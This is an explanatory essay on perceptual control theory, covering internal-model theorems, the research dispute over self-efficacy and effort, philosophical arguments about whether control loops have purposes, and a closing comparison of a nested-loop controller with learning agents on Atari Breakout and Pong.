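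In the mid-1970s, the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle*. Under this principle, a linear controller can remove an error completely, and keep doing so when the properties of the controlled system change slightly, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance or the moving target. For a constant disturbance, the copy is a single integrator, which keeps its output unchanged when the error is zero. The controller needs two integrators for a disturbance that drifts at a steady speed, which is why the loop with one was left with a lag. For a target that swings regularly, it needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

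This establishes that perfect control needs an internal structure that matches the world. But one integrator is a very small model, and the principle doesn't apply if a little error is acceptable. A simple proportional loop contains no such model, yet at high gain it cancels nearly all of the effect of a steady disturbance. People trail even a regular target slightly, so their tracking isn't perfect and doesn't require an internal oscillator either.

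Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues offered a different successor to Conant and Ashby's theorem in 2025. They proved that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its sensory input. These beliefs may be trivial and are part of the observer's interpretation, so the theorem doesn't show that the system contains a separate predictive part.

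A theorem that Jonathan Richens and colleagues published the same year comes closer to what most people mean by a model. It applies to agents that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals in an environment they can fully observe. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. Before 100 presses, someone asks the agent to aim either for at most k openings or for more than k. A competent agent will switch from one aim to the other when k is near 70, which reveals the probability. With enough such questions, one can recover a predictive model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The more steps the agent can handle and the less often it fails, the more accurate the model is.

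The proof doesn't cover agents that look only one step ahead, and a thermostat or a tracking loop has one goal at a time, so neither needs such a model. A person who can plan a journey with several changes of train is much more like the agents in the theorem. For a control hierarchy to plan such a journey as well as people do, its upper levels must somehow contain knowledge of what tends to follow what. The theorem leaves open whether that knowledge is in a separate forward model or spread through the settings of many loops.

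## Goals, confidence and effort in people at work

People usually talk about long-term plans, such as those for a degree or a year's sales, in terms of goals. In 1982 the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier argued that such a goal is a reference value, and that working toward it means reducing an error. IAPCT's *Psychology*, an overview from an international association of the theory's supporters, quotes them as saying they were building on Powers's reasoning about hierarchies.

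### Feelings as a sign of progress

Carver and Scheier later added a second loop, which controls how fast the error shrinks. It compares the actual rate of progress with a reference rate, and the person feels the difference as a good or bad feeling. Suppose someone has ten days to write a 40-page report and so aims for 4 pages a day. They feel good if they write 6 pages on the first day, although 34 remain, and bad on a day when they write only 2, even if the report is nearly finished.

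Progress faster than the reference rate is also an error, so a person who is ahead can be expected to ease off and turn to something else. Good feelings would then reduce effort on the task that produced them.

This resembles the pair of loops that moved a hand along a ruler, except that there the position loop set the reference velocity. Carver and Scheier's two loops run side by side, and the reference rate can come from several sources, such as a deadline. Without a deadline, a researcher may be able to infer the reference rate only from how the person feels, and then no feeling could contradict the theory.

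Carver and Scheier kept Powers's hierarchy, especially its top levels, but left out most of his theory's mechanisms. Their model is largely verbal, with no gains or delays to fit to one person's behavior, and random reorganization plays little part in it. In the model, when people run into difficulty, their expectation of success determines whether they try harder or give up. IAPCT complains that many psychologists who borrow from Powers omit reorganization or forget that his loops work continuously and in parallel. Carver and Scheier's looser version is easier to apply to careers and friendships, but it lacks the numerical predictions that made the tracking experiments informative.

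### Why people set harder goals

Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke, two of the best-known researchers on motivation, rejected the approach. Bandura had founded social cognitive theory, which gives a central place to *self-efficacy*, a person's belief in their ability to do a particular task. Locke had found that people usually perform better with specific, difficult goals than with vague or easy ones. In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), they argued that control theory concentrates on reducing discrepancies between goals and performance, whereas people also create them. For example, a runner who has just met a goal of 50 minutes for 10 kilometers may set a new one of 48, while a system that only reduced error would keep the goal at 50.

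That would be a serious objection to a single loop. In a hierarchy, a higher loop can create an error in a lower one while reducing its own. Suppose a saleswoman closes 20 contracts a month, exactly her target, and earns $150 on each. She makes $3,000 but wants $3,600, so the loop that controls her income raises the sales target to 24. This creates an error of 4 in the sales loop, and her income rises as she closes the gap.

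Jeffrey Vancouver, an organizational psychologist at Ohio University, has been control theory's main defender in this dispute. In *Response to Bandura*, he notes that nearly every theory of self-regulation, including Bandura's, describes a hierarchy of goals. In 1991 Bandura himself described people as judging their performance against internal standards and reacting to the result, which is close to what a comparator does.

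The reply makes predictions once someone specifies what the higher loop controls. If it controls income, raising the commission to $180 should bring her target back to 20, because 20 contracts would then earn $3,600. If it controls her rank among her colleagues, her target should depend on their sales and not on the commission. If she keeps raising her target regardless of the commission and her colleagues' sales, a defender could suggest that she is controlling a sense of challenge, which nobody can measure apart from the targets she sets.

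Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Powers's 1973 book makes a similar complaint about high-level goals such as communism. If someone hid Lenin's pen and paper and he did nothing else for the revolution, a control theorist could say that he had been controlling his social status all along. The result would be evidence against communism as the controlled variable, but it could not be evidence against the general claim that Lenin was controlling something. The reply to Bandura and Locke has the same weakness when nobody names the higher variable in advance.

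Vancouver points out that both theories predict confident people will take on harder goals, so studying which goals people choose can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ on how confidence affects effort once a person has accepted a goal.

### How confidence could reduce effort

Confident people generally perform better. Cinks and Austers (2021), in *Success and Failure Effect on Self-Efficacy and Performance*, cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies with an average correlation of .38 between confidence and performance. Bandura argues that this is because confidence makes people try harder and persist longer. But success also makes people confident, and someone with a talent for a task is likely both to do well at it and to be confident about it.

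Powers argued in 1991 that confidence could even have the opposite effect. Suppose a student wants 80 points on an exam, would get 60 if she took it today, and gains 2 points for every hour she studies. She needs 10 hours. If she believes she would already get 70, she plans 5 hours and ends up with 70. Her control loop is working properly, but its perceptual signal is too high, as a thermostat's would be if a hot lamp sat beneath its sensor. A student who would in fact get 70 today also plans 5 hours, and she gets her 80. Confidence reduces effort in both cases, but it leaves a student short of her goal only when it is mistaken.

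Vancouver and his colleagues looked for this effect in Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colors from the feedback on each guess. Better players were more confident, with a correlation of .54 between average confidence and average performance. Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001), in *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, then examined how confidence and performance changed within each of 56 students over successive games. Students became more confident after playing well, but they tended to do worse in the next game when they were more confident.

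Some of this could be a statistical artifact. A player's scores in ten games might vary only by luck. If a researcher measured each score from that player's average, successive scores would still have a correlation of about −.11, because the differences above and below the average must cancel out. If confidence simply rose and fell with the last score, higher confidence would then appear to lower the next one.

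The students' stated goals were also negatively related to their next score, which neither theory predicts. In a second study, with 185 students, the researchers assigned the goals themselves, and higher goals improved performance. Confidence was also positively related to performance among students with a difficult goal. Vancouver suspects that students in the first study reported the score they expected instead of a real goal, to avoid looking silly. That is plausible, but it is also a reason for caution about the same students' reports of confidence.

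An experiment can avoid these problems. In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) raised the confidence of 43 of 87 students, who then did worse than the others on the next game. LearnLab's *Overconfidence in Self-Efficacy* describes one way to raise confidence in Mastermind, in which the program changes the first few solutions to match the players' guesses. Players who win this way also get less practice at reasoning from feedback, which alone might lower their next score. In the other 2002 study, of 104 students, confident players were more likely to think they had taken proper account of the feedback, and they made more logical errors. This fits the proposed mechanism well, because a player who perceives the clues as already dealt with has no error to correct by thinking further.

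### Exams and moving boards

Vancouver and Kendall (2006), in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, followed 63 students through five exams in one course. About two days before each exam, the students estimated the grade they would get if they took it immediately. Students with higher estimates generally did better. But when a student's estimate was higher than usual for them, they planned to study less and got a slightly lower grade.

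The effect on grades is fragile. Its original p-value was .046, just under the conventional limit of .05, and it rose to .051 when Vancouver repeated the analysis with newer software. Vancouver says he never expected to detect an effect on grades and looked for one only because a reviewer asked. The effect on planned study time remained, but it is less surprising, because a student who has already done most of the work will be more confident and have less left to do.

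Vancouver, More and Yoder (2008), in *Self-efficacy and resource allocation*, separated the decision to accept a goal from the effort that follows. Students had three minutes to "nail" as many boards as possible by clicking on squares that moved randomly around a screen. Before each board appeared, they learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, from 0 to 10 seconds. Beck and Schmidt (2015), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, report that students were more likely to skip small boards than large ones, but spent longer on the small boards they attempted.

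The relation between confidence and effort therefore has a jump. If a large board takes about 3 seconds, a small one 7 and a tiny one 15, a person might sensibly spend 3 seconds on the large board, 7 on the small one and none on the tiny one. A person with very little confidence makes no effort, someone with slightly more makes the greatest effort, and effort then falls as confidence rises further. This can reconcile the two camps, since confidence helps a person take on a goal and then reduces the effort the goal seems to need. However, changing a board's size changes both how hard the task is and how hard people believe it is, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of belief.

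In 2014, Vancouver, Gullekson and others found a similar trade-off when they compared different groups of people. Raising confidence lowered motivation and the quality of the work on each task, but people attempted more tasks. Until then, negative effects had appeared mainly when researchers compared the same people over time.

Beck and Schmidt argue that such effects can be useful. They expected people to economize mainly when time is short, and found this in a mathematics test. Under time pressure, people who spent a moderate amount of time did best overall, because extra minutes on one problem help less and less while other problems go unanswered. An employee who stops polishing a report because it already seems good enough may produce a worse report but do better work over the whole day.

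### The rebuttal and the meta-analysis

In 2003, Bandura and Locke responded to the Mastermind studies by citing nine meta-analyses and the large literature on goal setting, which they said contradict the idea that belief in one's capabilities is self-debilitating. But most of the research linking confidence to better performance compares different people, and Vancouver agrees that confident people do better in such comparisons. His claim was also narrower than the one they attacked, since he expected a weak negative effect of confidence under certain conditions.

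Bandura returned to the dispute in 2012 with a 36-page editorial that listed 20 methodological deficiencies in Vancouver's studies. Vancouver calls 15 of them false or mostly false and five "true, but trivial". One was that Mastermind is a guessing game, a claim that is hard to defend when some people are consistently better at it than others. Another was that the researchers had not measured the discrepancy that is supposed to drive effort. Vancouver answered that control theory does not expect people to be aware of such discrepancies, so asking about them might achieve little. This answer is consistent with Powers, but it leaves the theory's central quantity unobserved in studies that need it, whereas in tracking experiments a researcher can at least measure the distance between the cursor and the target.

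The best summary of the evidence over time comes from Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*. They pooled studies that had followed the same people over repeated performances, and corrected the correlations for errors of measurement:

| Relation within a person | Correlation | After allowing for a steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and later performance | .23 | .06 (not significant) |
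| Past performance and later confidence | .40 | .30 |

The adjustment matters because practice tends to improve both performance and confidence, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. With that trend removed, confidence accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in a person's later performance, while past performance accounts for 9% of the variation in later confidence.

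These numbers count against the view that confidence drives performance. Bandura's side could answer that if growing confidence is one reason people improve steadily, removing the steady improvement also removes part of confidence's effect. The numbers do not support a general negative effect either. Across the tasks and conditions that Sitzmann and Yeo compared, the correlation between confidence and later performance ranged from −.02 to .33.

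Individual studies show a similar pattern. Richard, Diefendorff and Martin (2006), in *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation*, found in a classroom and in a laboratory that good performance raised later confidence, but did not find a positive effect of confidence on performance. In the thesis *Exploring the possible negative effects of self-efficacy upon performance*, golfers made 800 putts each, to address the complaint that earlier experiments were too short. Confidence had a positive effect on putting in only one of four sessions, and that effect was weak. However, Locke, Frederick and Lee had found that confidence still predicted performance when they controlled for past performance. *The self-efficacy and academic performance reciprocal relationship* (2023) still describes research as generally supporting Bandura's position that confidence and performance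 influence each other, but says that few studies have examined what changes the strength of the relation.

### Can one theory predict both signs?

Vancouver and Purl (2017), in *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance*, presented a computer model in which confidence can raise effort, lower it or leave it unchanged. The model specifies the processes that produce each outcome, which responds to the concern that a theory allowing all three seems compatible with any result. Confidence makes the simulated person more likely to choose a goal, but can also distort their estimate of their progress. The model reproduced the results of an earlier experiment by Schmidt and DeShon, in which confidence lowered performance when feedback was ambiguous and raised it when feedback was clear.

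This improves on the verbal argument because the sign now depends on something an experimenter can change. The student who wrongly expects 70 would plan the right number of hours if she took a practice exam and got 60. But Vancouver and Purl knew Schmidt and DeShon's results when they built the model, so the comparison shows that the model can explain those results, not that it can predict new ones. They also discuss how much their account overlaps with social cognitive theory. An explanation in which people misjudge their progress does not require Powers's eleven levels, or even a continuous loop.

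The evidence suggests that building up people's confidence, as managers and trainers are often told to do, helps most when they would otherwise not attempt a task. If they are already committed to it, accurate information about their progress is probably more useful.

### A warm welcome and a small following

The learning theorist Hobart Mowrer looked forward in 1960 to the further development of Powers's ideas "with high expectation", and Carl Rogers, the founder of person-centered therapy, recommended the 1973 book to every behavioral scientist. Thomas Kuhn, the historian who popularized the phrase "paradigm shift", also praised Powers's work. Yet only a handful of people still do research in Powers's tradition, according to Slate Star Codex. The idea that people regulate themselves toward goals is now common in psychology, but mostly in versions like Carver and Scheier's.

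Supporters tend to blame misunderstanding. IAPCT says circular causation never caught on in mainstream psychology. Lindsay reviewed Powers's work in 1974 and was friendly but unconvinced. In 2015, he wrote that he had felt at the time that the work was "misunderstood and undervalued". In the review, he wrote that many psychologists already thought stimulus-response theory was limited, so they would see Powers as attacking an outdated opponent and miss his deeper criticism of how they think about causes.

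Another explanation is the supporters' own manner. In *Newcomer one*, a contributor to their mailing list described "an us against the world attitude" and added that there was some truth behind it. The contributor also pointed out that psychology no longer treats purpose as an evil, since Locke's goal-setting theory was by then the most popular theory of motivation in organizational psychology. Supporters who present their movement as the only science of purpose will find it hard to recruit people who believe they already study purpose.

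The theory's content also gave psychologists reasons to hold back. *Behaving Man* found the theory much less credible above about the sixth level, where Powers hardly used the model of signals and comparators, and it called learning the least enlightened part of Powers's book. More than 40 years later, Slate Star Codex also found the lower levels convincing and the higher ones doubtful. The theory was least useful at those higher levels, where social and organizational psychologists do almost all their work.

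Misunderstanding probably explains some of the neglect of perceptual control theory among psychologists who never learned control engineering. It explains much less of the neglect in movement research, where people know what a reference signal is and many still chose predictive models.

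## Does a stack of control loops have purposes?

Researchers can put a reference signal into a model of movement without deciding whether it is a purpose. Powers was sure that it was. "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose," Powers wrote in 1978. The argument for this runs through several of his papers and has five steps:

1. Organisms reach the same result by different actions. A pigeon that has learned to walk in a figure eight places its feet differently each time round, and it still walks a figure eight if someone tips the cage.
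2. A physical system can do this if it compares what it perceives with a reference value and acts on the difference.
3. The reference value exists while the system is acting, so no future state has to cause a present action.
4. An experimenter can find the value by disturbing the variable and seeing what the system defends.
5. The reference value is therefore what people have been calling a purpose, and a purpose is a physical fact, not a matter of interpretation.

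The third step is sound, as the 1943 paper on purpose and feedback had already shown. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* observes that past experience, not a future event, guides people looking for misplaced car keys. This fits Powers's view that a reference value is a stored memory of an earlier perception.

Powers cited the automatic controllers of the 1930s as an "existence theorem" showing that a physical system can behave this way. Their wires and motors could bring a variable to a preselected state and keep it there, so purpose of this kind needs no non-physical ingredient.

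Behaviorists thought they could already explain purpose. In a 1973 letter to *Science* that Powers later reprinted, William Baum of Harvard wrote that they explained it by the past consequences of behavior. On this view, the purpose of a rat's lever press lies in the rat's history. But that history can affect what the rat does today only through a lasting change in the rat, and Powers was proposing what that change is.

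In another letter, Hayne Reese of West Virginia University complained that Powers had not given "reference signal" an adequate definition based on observation. This complaint is unfair when applied to the reference *value*. Powers's article describes a soldier standing at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of 1 kilogram should lift a slack arm to about 30 degrees, but it lifts the soldier's by only 1 degree. The reference value is the angle at which the muscles make no correction.

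Reese's objection has merit for the reference *signal*. An experimenter can also find a virtual reference, like the temperature of the room with two competing machines, that no signal in the system represents. Powers saw the same problem in groups and wrote that an army will never be a control system in the sense that a person is, because only the people in it have senses and make comparisons. By his standard, then, a purpose needs a physical location inside the system, and behavior alone can't reveal that location.

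Philosophers mostly dispute the last step, which identifies the reference value with purpose. In a 1986 essay, Powers wrote that life has purposes at every level, down to the enzymes that repair DNA, and that consciousness, language and complexity are irrelevant. His critics think these three features are much of what distinguishes a purpose from a mere mechanism.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

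The dispute began with the 1943 paper, in which Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which a system reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. In 1950, *Philosophy of Science*, which had published the paper, printed a criticism by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply and a rejoinder in a single issue.

Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without implicitly relying on a human purpose. Otherwise, any state in which a process ended could count as its goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked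 what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism was steering.

While the chase lasts, there may be no difference between a human driver and the mechanism. Over a longer stretch of behavior, they differ in the range of things that can change the goal. A human driver who recognizes the man as his brother will probably brake, and one who sees a police car may drive on as if innocent. The mechanism will do neither unless its designer thought of it.

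Taylor himself held that purposeful behavior requires a desire for something and a belief that the behavior will help bring it about. Neither has to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. If that counts as a belief, a driver's control loop might have one too, since the loop works only if pressing the pedal makes the car go faster. An older definition, from Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), is harder for a simple loop to meet. Perry held that an action has a purpose when it happens because it agrees with the agent's expectation. A thermostat has no such expectation, since nothing in it represents what the furnace will do.

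In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler found two more gaps in the 1943 definition. A cat may crouch for an hour in front of an empty mousehole. It can't reach a correlation with a mouse that isn't there or receive signals from one, yet it is plainly after a mouse. If there is a mouse in the hole and a bowl of cream across the room, the definition doesn't settle which one the cat is waiting for, because the cat could end up with either.

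Perceptual control theory handles both cases better than the 1943 paper did. A reference value specifies a perception, so the cat can have one for catching a mouse even when there is no mouse. An experimenter can test whether the cat is waiting for the cream by moving the bowl and seeing if the cat responds.

The cat's waiting is harder to explain. When there is no mouse, the cat's error is at its largest, so a simple loop would produce its greatest output, but the cat hardly moves. Powers would need a higher loop that keeps the cat still until something stirs. That loop would be one of his "programs", a level with hardly any working models.

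### Springs and stars

A spring pulls a weight back toward its resting position x₀ with a force of k(x₀ − x), which has the same form as a control loop's output, G(r − q). If r is a purpose, why isn't x₀ one too, and why wasn't a ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl trying to get there?

One answer is that the spring has no energy source of its own. Stretching a spring with a stiffness of 10 newtons per centimeter by 2 centimeters takes 0.2 joules, and the spring can give back no more than that. A furnace that responds to a small drop in temperature may release thousands of joules a second, none of which came from the draft that cooled the room. Powers complained that Wiener, in the debate with Taylor, failed to distinguish a passive compass from a homing missile, which drives itself.

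That condition is still too broad. If something slightly compresses the core of a star like the Sun, fusion speeds up, and the extra heat expands the core until fusion slows down again. The star burns its own fuel and opposes the disturbance, but hardly anyone would say it is trying to stay the same size.

The star lacks a separate reference. Someone can turn a thermostat from 20 to 23°C without changing any other part, but no part of the star represents a target size that could be reset. Powers's 1978 analysis is compatible with requiring a separate reference. It describes the organism by a general function with an adjustable constant term, which he expected to become the observable evidence of an inner purpose. A toilet cistern would still meet this requirement, since a plumber can bend the float arm to change the water level, but springs and stars would not.

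A thermostat and a room also affect each other, so it might seem just as true that the room controls the thermostat. Powers answered this with algebra. For the simple loop in which q = o + d, the output is

o = G(r − d) / (1 + G).

With a gain of 30, a 1-degree change in the setting moves the output by 30/31 of a degree, as much as a 1-degree change in the disturbance does. The loop keeps the weather from changing the temperature much, but nothing similarly limits the setting's effect on the output. The room doesn't control the furnace, because it would have to amplify the effects of the furnace's output to do so, and it doesn't amplify them.

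### Guidance from outside

McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, instead looks for the source of purpose in a system's surroundings. In this account, goal-directed systems show *persistence*, returning to their path after an error, and *plasticity*, finding the same path from different starting points. Both are possible because each system moves within a larger structure that guides it, as the sound field around a ship guides a homing torpedo. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, adds that the guidance has to be partial, because an entity with too much freedom wanders off and one with too little can't make errors and recover from them.

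Mechanisms still matter in this theory. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a beetle that moves away from a dung pile wherever it starts, but needs its eyes, nerves and motor controls to do so.

McShea is right that a loop with nothing to sense can't control anything. A torpedo that homes in on sound can't find a ship in a silent sea. But the field doesn't determine the goal. If a technician reversed two wires, the torpedo would steer away from the same sound, and a thermostat turned up by 3 degrees responds differently to the same air. The field provides information about the torpedo's position relative to the ship, but something inside the torpedo has to determine whether it steers toward the ship or away from it.

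The two accounts are closer when applied to human beings. McShea, in *Recent Research*, describes wants as directing thoughts and behavior from above, but calls this application speculative. Such a want looks much like a higher loop that sets the references of lower ones.

Tugby's *Teleology* rejects all attempts to reduce goal-directedness to something else. Tugby argues that many cases of goal-directedness rest on *powers*, such as the solubility of salt, which are directed toward their own effects. If that is right, Powers's theory has not explained directedness, because the parts of a control loop already have it. But a furnace's power is directed toward heat, not toward a particular temperature such as 20°C. Even on Tugby's view, we need the reference value to explain why the system has this goal and not another.

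### Whose goal is it?

One might say that the setting on a thermostat is the owner's purpose and not the thermostat's, just as a shopping list records what a shopper wants but has no wants of its own.

Powers could reply that where a goal came from doesn't determine whose goal it is. In a later part of his example, the soldier points at a passing helicopter because of an order. Pointing is still the soldier's purpose, because the order had to work through goals the soldier already had, and it could have failed. The thermostat has no other goals that a new setting has to work through.

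Suppose an engineer adds a second loop to the thermostat that keeps the monthly heating bill at $100 by lowering the temperature setting whenever spending runs ahead. The temperature setting now comes from inside the machine, and may be lower than the owner would like on a cold evening. But the owner still chose the $100 target, so the objection that the goal comes from outside the machine now applies to the second loop, and adding a third would only move it up another level.

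In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) propose conditions for agency that adding more control loops would not meet. On their account, an agent is an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity, is the active side in its interactions with them, and regulates those interactions by a norm that comes from its own need to keep going. A thermostat is unharmed if the room freezes, but a bacterium that stops finding food eventually falls apart, including the sensors and motors it used to search. The bacterium has failed by its own standard, since it has no owner who could have set one.

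This is a good account of what the thermostat lacks. Powers's stack of loops lacks it too, but his whole theory comes closer to providing it, because the organism's survival depends on its intrinsic variables. If the theory is right, it would be more accurate to say that the organism has purposes than that its hierarchy does.

However, survival doesn't always determine what a person is trying to do. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes how an infected person's body defends a higher temperature than usual, which helps the immune system. A patient at 38°C shivers and wants more blankets while the fever is rising to 39°C, but sweats at the same temperature while the fever is falling. One would expect this difference if the reference value had changed. Some physiologists would say instead that the balance between several loops had shifted.

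Either way, the fever serves the patient's survival, but the patient may take aspirin to bring it down. If we ask what the patient is trying to do, the answer is to lower the fever. A hunger striker pursues a goal that works directly against staying alive. Defenders of the self-maintenance view can answer that habits and ways of life also sustain themselves, and so have norms of their own. That would give norms to the hunger striker's principles, but equally to an addiction.

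### What a second level adds

The soldier who points at the helicopter still resists a brief push on the arm, but over several seconds the arm moves up and to the side as the helicopter approaches. The arm stays still if the helicopter hovers, and follows it if the experimenter radios the pilot to move. The soldier is therefore controlling the difference between the direction of the arm and the direction of the helicopter by changing the arm's reference angle.

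A stack of loops has a distinction between ends and means that a single loop lacks. The soldier will give up any particular arm position to keep pointing, but not the other way around. An observer who knows this can explain why the arm moved and predict where it will go next. The stack can also keep pursuing its goal when one means fails, as the arm with the jammed elbow showed.

A hierarchy of control loops can resolve a conflict between goals only where a higher loop can change one of them. In a 1979 paper on freedom in social life, Powers pointed out that goals that draw on the same limited means can't all vary freely. A person who has set aside 9 hours a day for work and 8 for sleep has 7 left for everything else, and any other figure creates a conflict.

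### The top of the stack

A chain of reasons for an action has to end somewhere. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a Mr. Smith who buys a newspaper to check stock prices, checks them to build up his savings, and saves to retire at sixty. Someone who keeps asking why will eventually get the answer "because". In 1973 Powers acknowledged that adding a level only moves the question of goals' ultimate origin to that level. Goals at the top level come from inheritance or from whatever random reorganization had produced when it stopped.

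There is little reason to think that a reference value is a purpose only if another purpose set it. If that were required, the reference values at the top of the stack wouldn't be purposes, and so neither would anything below them. But nobody chose to dislike pain, and avoiding pain is as clear a purpose as any. A goal that arose by chance can also be a purpose. Someone who took up the cello because the violin class was full can be just as devoted to it as someone who always dreamed of playing.

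The regress is a bigger problem for Powers's claim that organisms determine themselves. He made an exception for the highest level, but Reese objected that the model has no free will even below that level, because the reference and the perception determine the error, and the error determines the response. Reese was right about the model, but free will faces this difficulty in any deterministic system, and a system can have a purpose without having chosen it freely.

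People also sometimes seem to give up a principle because they have heard a good argument against it. In Powers's model of learning, a principle changes when a persistent error causes random reorganization. An argument could perhaps cause such an error, but the changes that followed wouldn't depend on what the argument said.

### Beliefs, reasons and feelings

Two travelers want to catch the same train, but they act differently because one thinks it leaves at five and the other thinks it leaves at six. If the first hears that the train is running an hour late, she cancels her taxi, orders a coffee and phones the friend who is meeting her. This one belief changes three plans, and it would be just as useful to someone who wanted to miss the train.

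If a driver's control loop has a belief about the pedal, that belief can only help to control speed, because the assumption that pressing the pedal speeds up the car is part of the loop's wiring. Powers's hierarchy is more flexible, because many higher loops can share one perceptual signal. A perception of how much time is left could feed into loops for the taxi, the coffee and the friend. But the theory lacks a working account of how a station announcement changes that perception.

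A hierarchy can represent some reasons. If the newspaper stops printing stock prices, buying it no longer reduces any error in the loop above, so Mr. Smith no longer has that reason to buy it. But he can also ask whether retiring at sixty is worth wanting. A comparator measures how far a perception is from its reference value, but doesn't evaluate the reference value itself. Powers could say that a higher loop does this by comparing retirement at sixty with a principle or with Mr. Smith's idea of a good life. That is plausible up to a point, but Mr. Smith can also question the principle, and the highest loop has no loop above it to evaluate its reference value.

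A system can probably control something without feeling anything. An error is only a difference between two signals, and nobody has reason to think that a thermostat suffers when the room is 10 degrees too cold. People also keep their balance and hold a steady speed without feeling much. Powers was therefore entitled to leave consciousness out of his definition. But whether it is bad *for* a system to have its goals frustrated may well depend on whether it feels anything, and the theory doesn't address that.

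### The player who would rather be deceived

If organisms control their perceptions, their purposes might seem to be about perceptions too. Powers came close to saying this in 1978, when he wrote that a control system's inputs contain every consequence of its actions that could matter to it.

Suppose Ann and Ben are each about to play for a chess title. A friend offers to bribe the opponent to lose convincingly and then have a hypnotist erase the player's memory of the offer. Ann accepts because she would rather be deceived than lose, while Ben has the opposite preference and refuses. The deal guarantees Ben the perceptions of a winner, so if he cared only about having those, he would have no reason to refuse.

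Perceptual control theory can describe what Ben does. When he hears the offer, he knows the win would be fake, and the thought of a fake win causes an error in some loop concerned with fairness. In that sense Ben is controlling a perception, just as Ann is. But this shows only that perceptions guide him, not that they are his goal. Similarly, people see a tree by means of an image on the retina, but they see the tree rather than the image.

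Suppose the friend bribes Ben's opponent anyway and never tells Ben. Ben wins and celebrates, and all the relevant errors are zero. He wanted to win fairly and didn't, but the theory has no term for this failure, because it measures success by the error.

One could add such a term by calling it a failure when a perceptual signal misrepresents the world, but that requires an account of what a signal represents even when it is wrong. If a lamp warms a thermostat's sensor, the signal is wrong because the designer meant it to represent the temperature of the room. For animals, evolution may determine what a signal represents. A sweet taste plausibly represents sugar because animals that sought out sweet things got energy from them, so the sweet taste of saccharin misrepresents what the animal is eating. Neither kind of answer is precise enough to distinguish a fair win at chess from a convincing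 fake.

The ambiguity also affects the theory's everyday examples. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of a woman in San Francisco who flies to New York to visit her sick son, because staying at home would disturb her perception of herself as a good mother. If she cared only about that self-image, it would be easier to persuade herself that he'd rather be left alone, but a mother who wants her son to get well would want to know how he really is.

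An experimenter could look for this difference by offering people a free and reliable check on something that already appears to be as they want it. The check can't reduce the error in a loop that controls only its own signal, but it could create one. Someone who cares about the facts will often accept the check. People sometimes accept such checks and sometimes decline them, and some put off medical tests because the result might be bad.

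A hierarchy could include loops that control how trustworthy other perceptions are, for example by comparing two independent sources. Both sources can be wrong, but the more such checks a system makes, the harder it is to satisfy its goal by tampering with one signal, and the more sense it makes to say that the goal is about the world.

Life insurance is a clear exception to Powers's remark about inputs. A parent who buys it pays for something that will happen after they die, when they will have no inputs. A good forgery of the policy would be just as reassuring, but no such parent would knowingly buy one.

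### Three senses of purpose

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things:

| Sense | What it requires | Example | What Powers's argument establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | An adjustable reference value that the system defends by its own efforts | A thermostat | That a purely physical system can have this |
| Middling | Goals set inside the system to serve other goals, more than one means to them, and something at stake for the system itself | An animal looking for food | How it could work, if the theory includes intrinsic variables |
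| Strong | Aims about the world that the system can plan for, give reasons for and revise | A person deciding when to retire | Neither that a stack of loops has this nor that it can't |

Springs and stars don't have purposes in the weak sense, and the tracking experiments are good evidence that people do. The evidence of nested loops in movement gives some support for purposes in the middling sense. But in Powers's theory, reorganization ties an animal's goals to its survival, and researchers have hardly tested reorganization.

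Powers wrote in 1986 that purpose works just as people have always thought it does. People have usually meant purpose in the strong sense, and he offered the same account for enzymes. To support his claim about people, someone would have to build a stack of loops in which news of a late train changes the taxi, the coffee and the phone call, and which would also turn down the bribe.

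## What the theory implies about goals in AI agents

Nobody has built a machine like that on Powers's plan, but a much simpler one plays video games. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2021) presents a controller for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and Pong, a crude form of table tennis. The controller has four nested loops and does not learn.

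The top loop perceives the distance between the paddle and the ball and has a reference value of zero. Its error sets the reference value for the paddle's direction. The direction loop sets the reference value for the paddle's position, and the position loop sets the one for pressing the left and right buttons. Every loop has a gain of 1. Gulrez and Mansell compared the controller's best scores with published scores for programs that had learned the games by trial and error:

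| Player | Breakout | Pong | Screen images used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual controller | 862 | 18 | 0 |
| RADAR | over 600 | 21 | 200 million |
| DQN | 401 | 21 | 10 million |
| DreamerV2 | 312 | 21 | 200 million |
| Rainbow | 120 | 21 | 200 million |
| SimPLe | 16.4 | 5.2 | 4 million |
| Human record | 864 | 21 | – |
| Random play | 2 | −20 | – |

The 862 in the Breakout column overstates the controller's usual performance, because it was the best result in 500 games. Gulrez and Mansell also report an "average highest score" of more than 400, about level with DQN. In Pong, the controller did worse than all but one of the learning programs, although it scored the full 21 points in a mode that let it act on every image.

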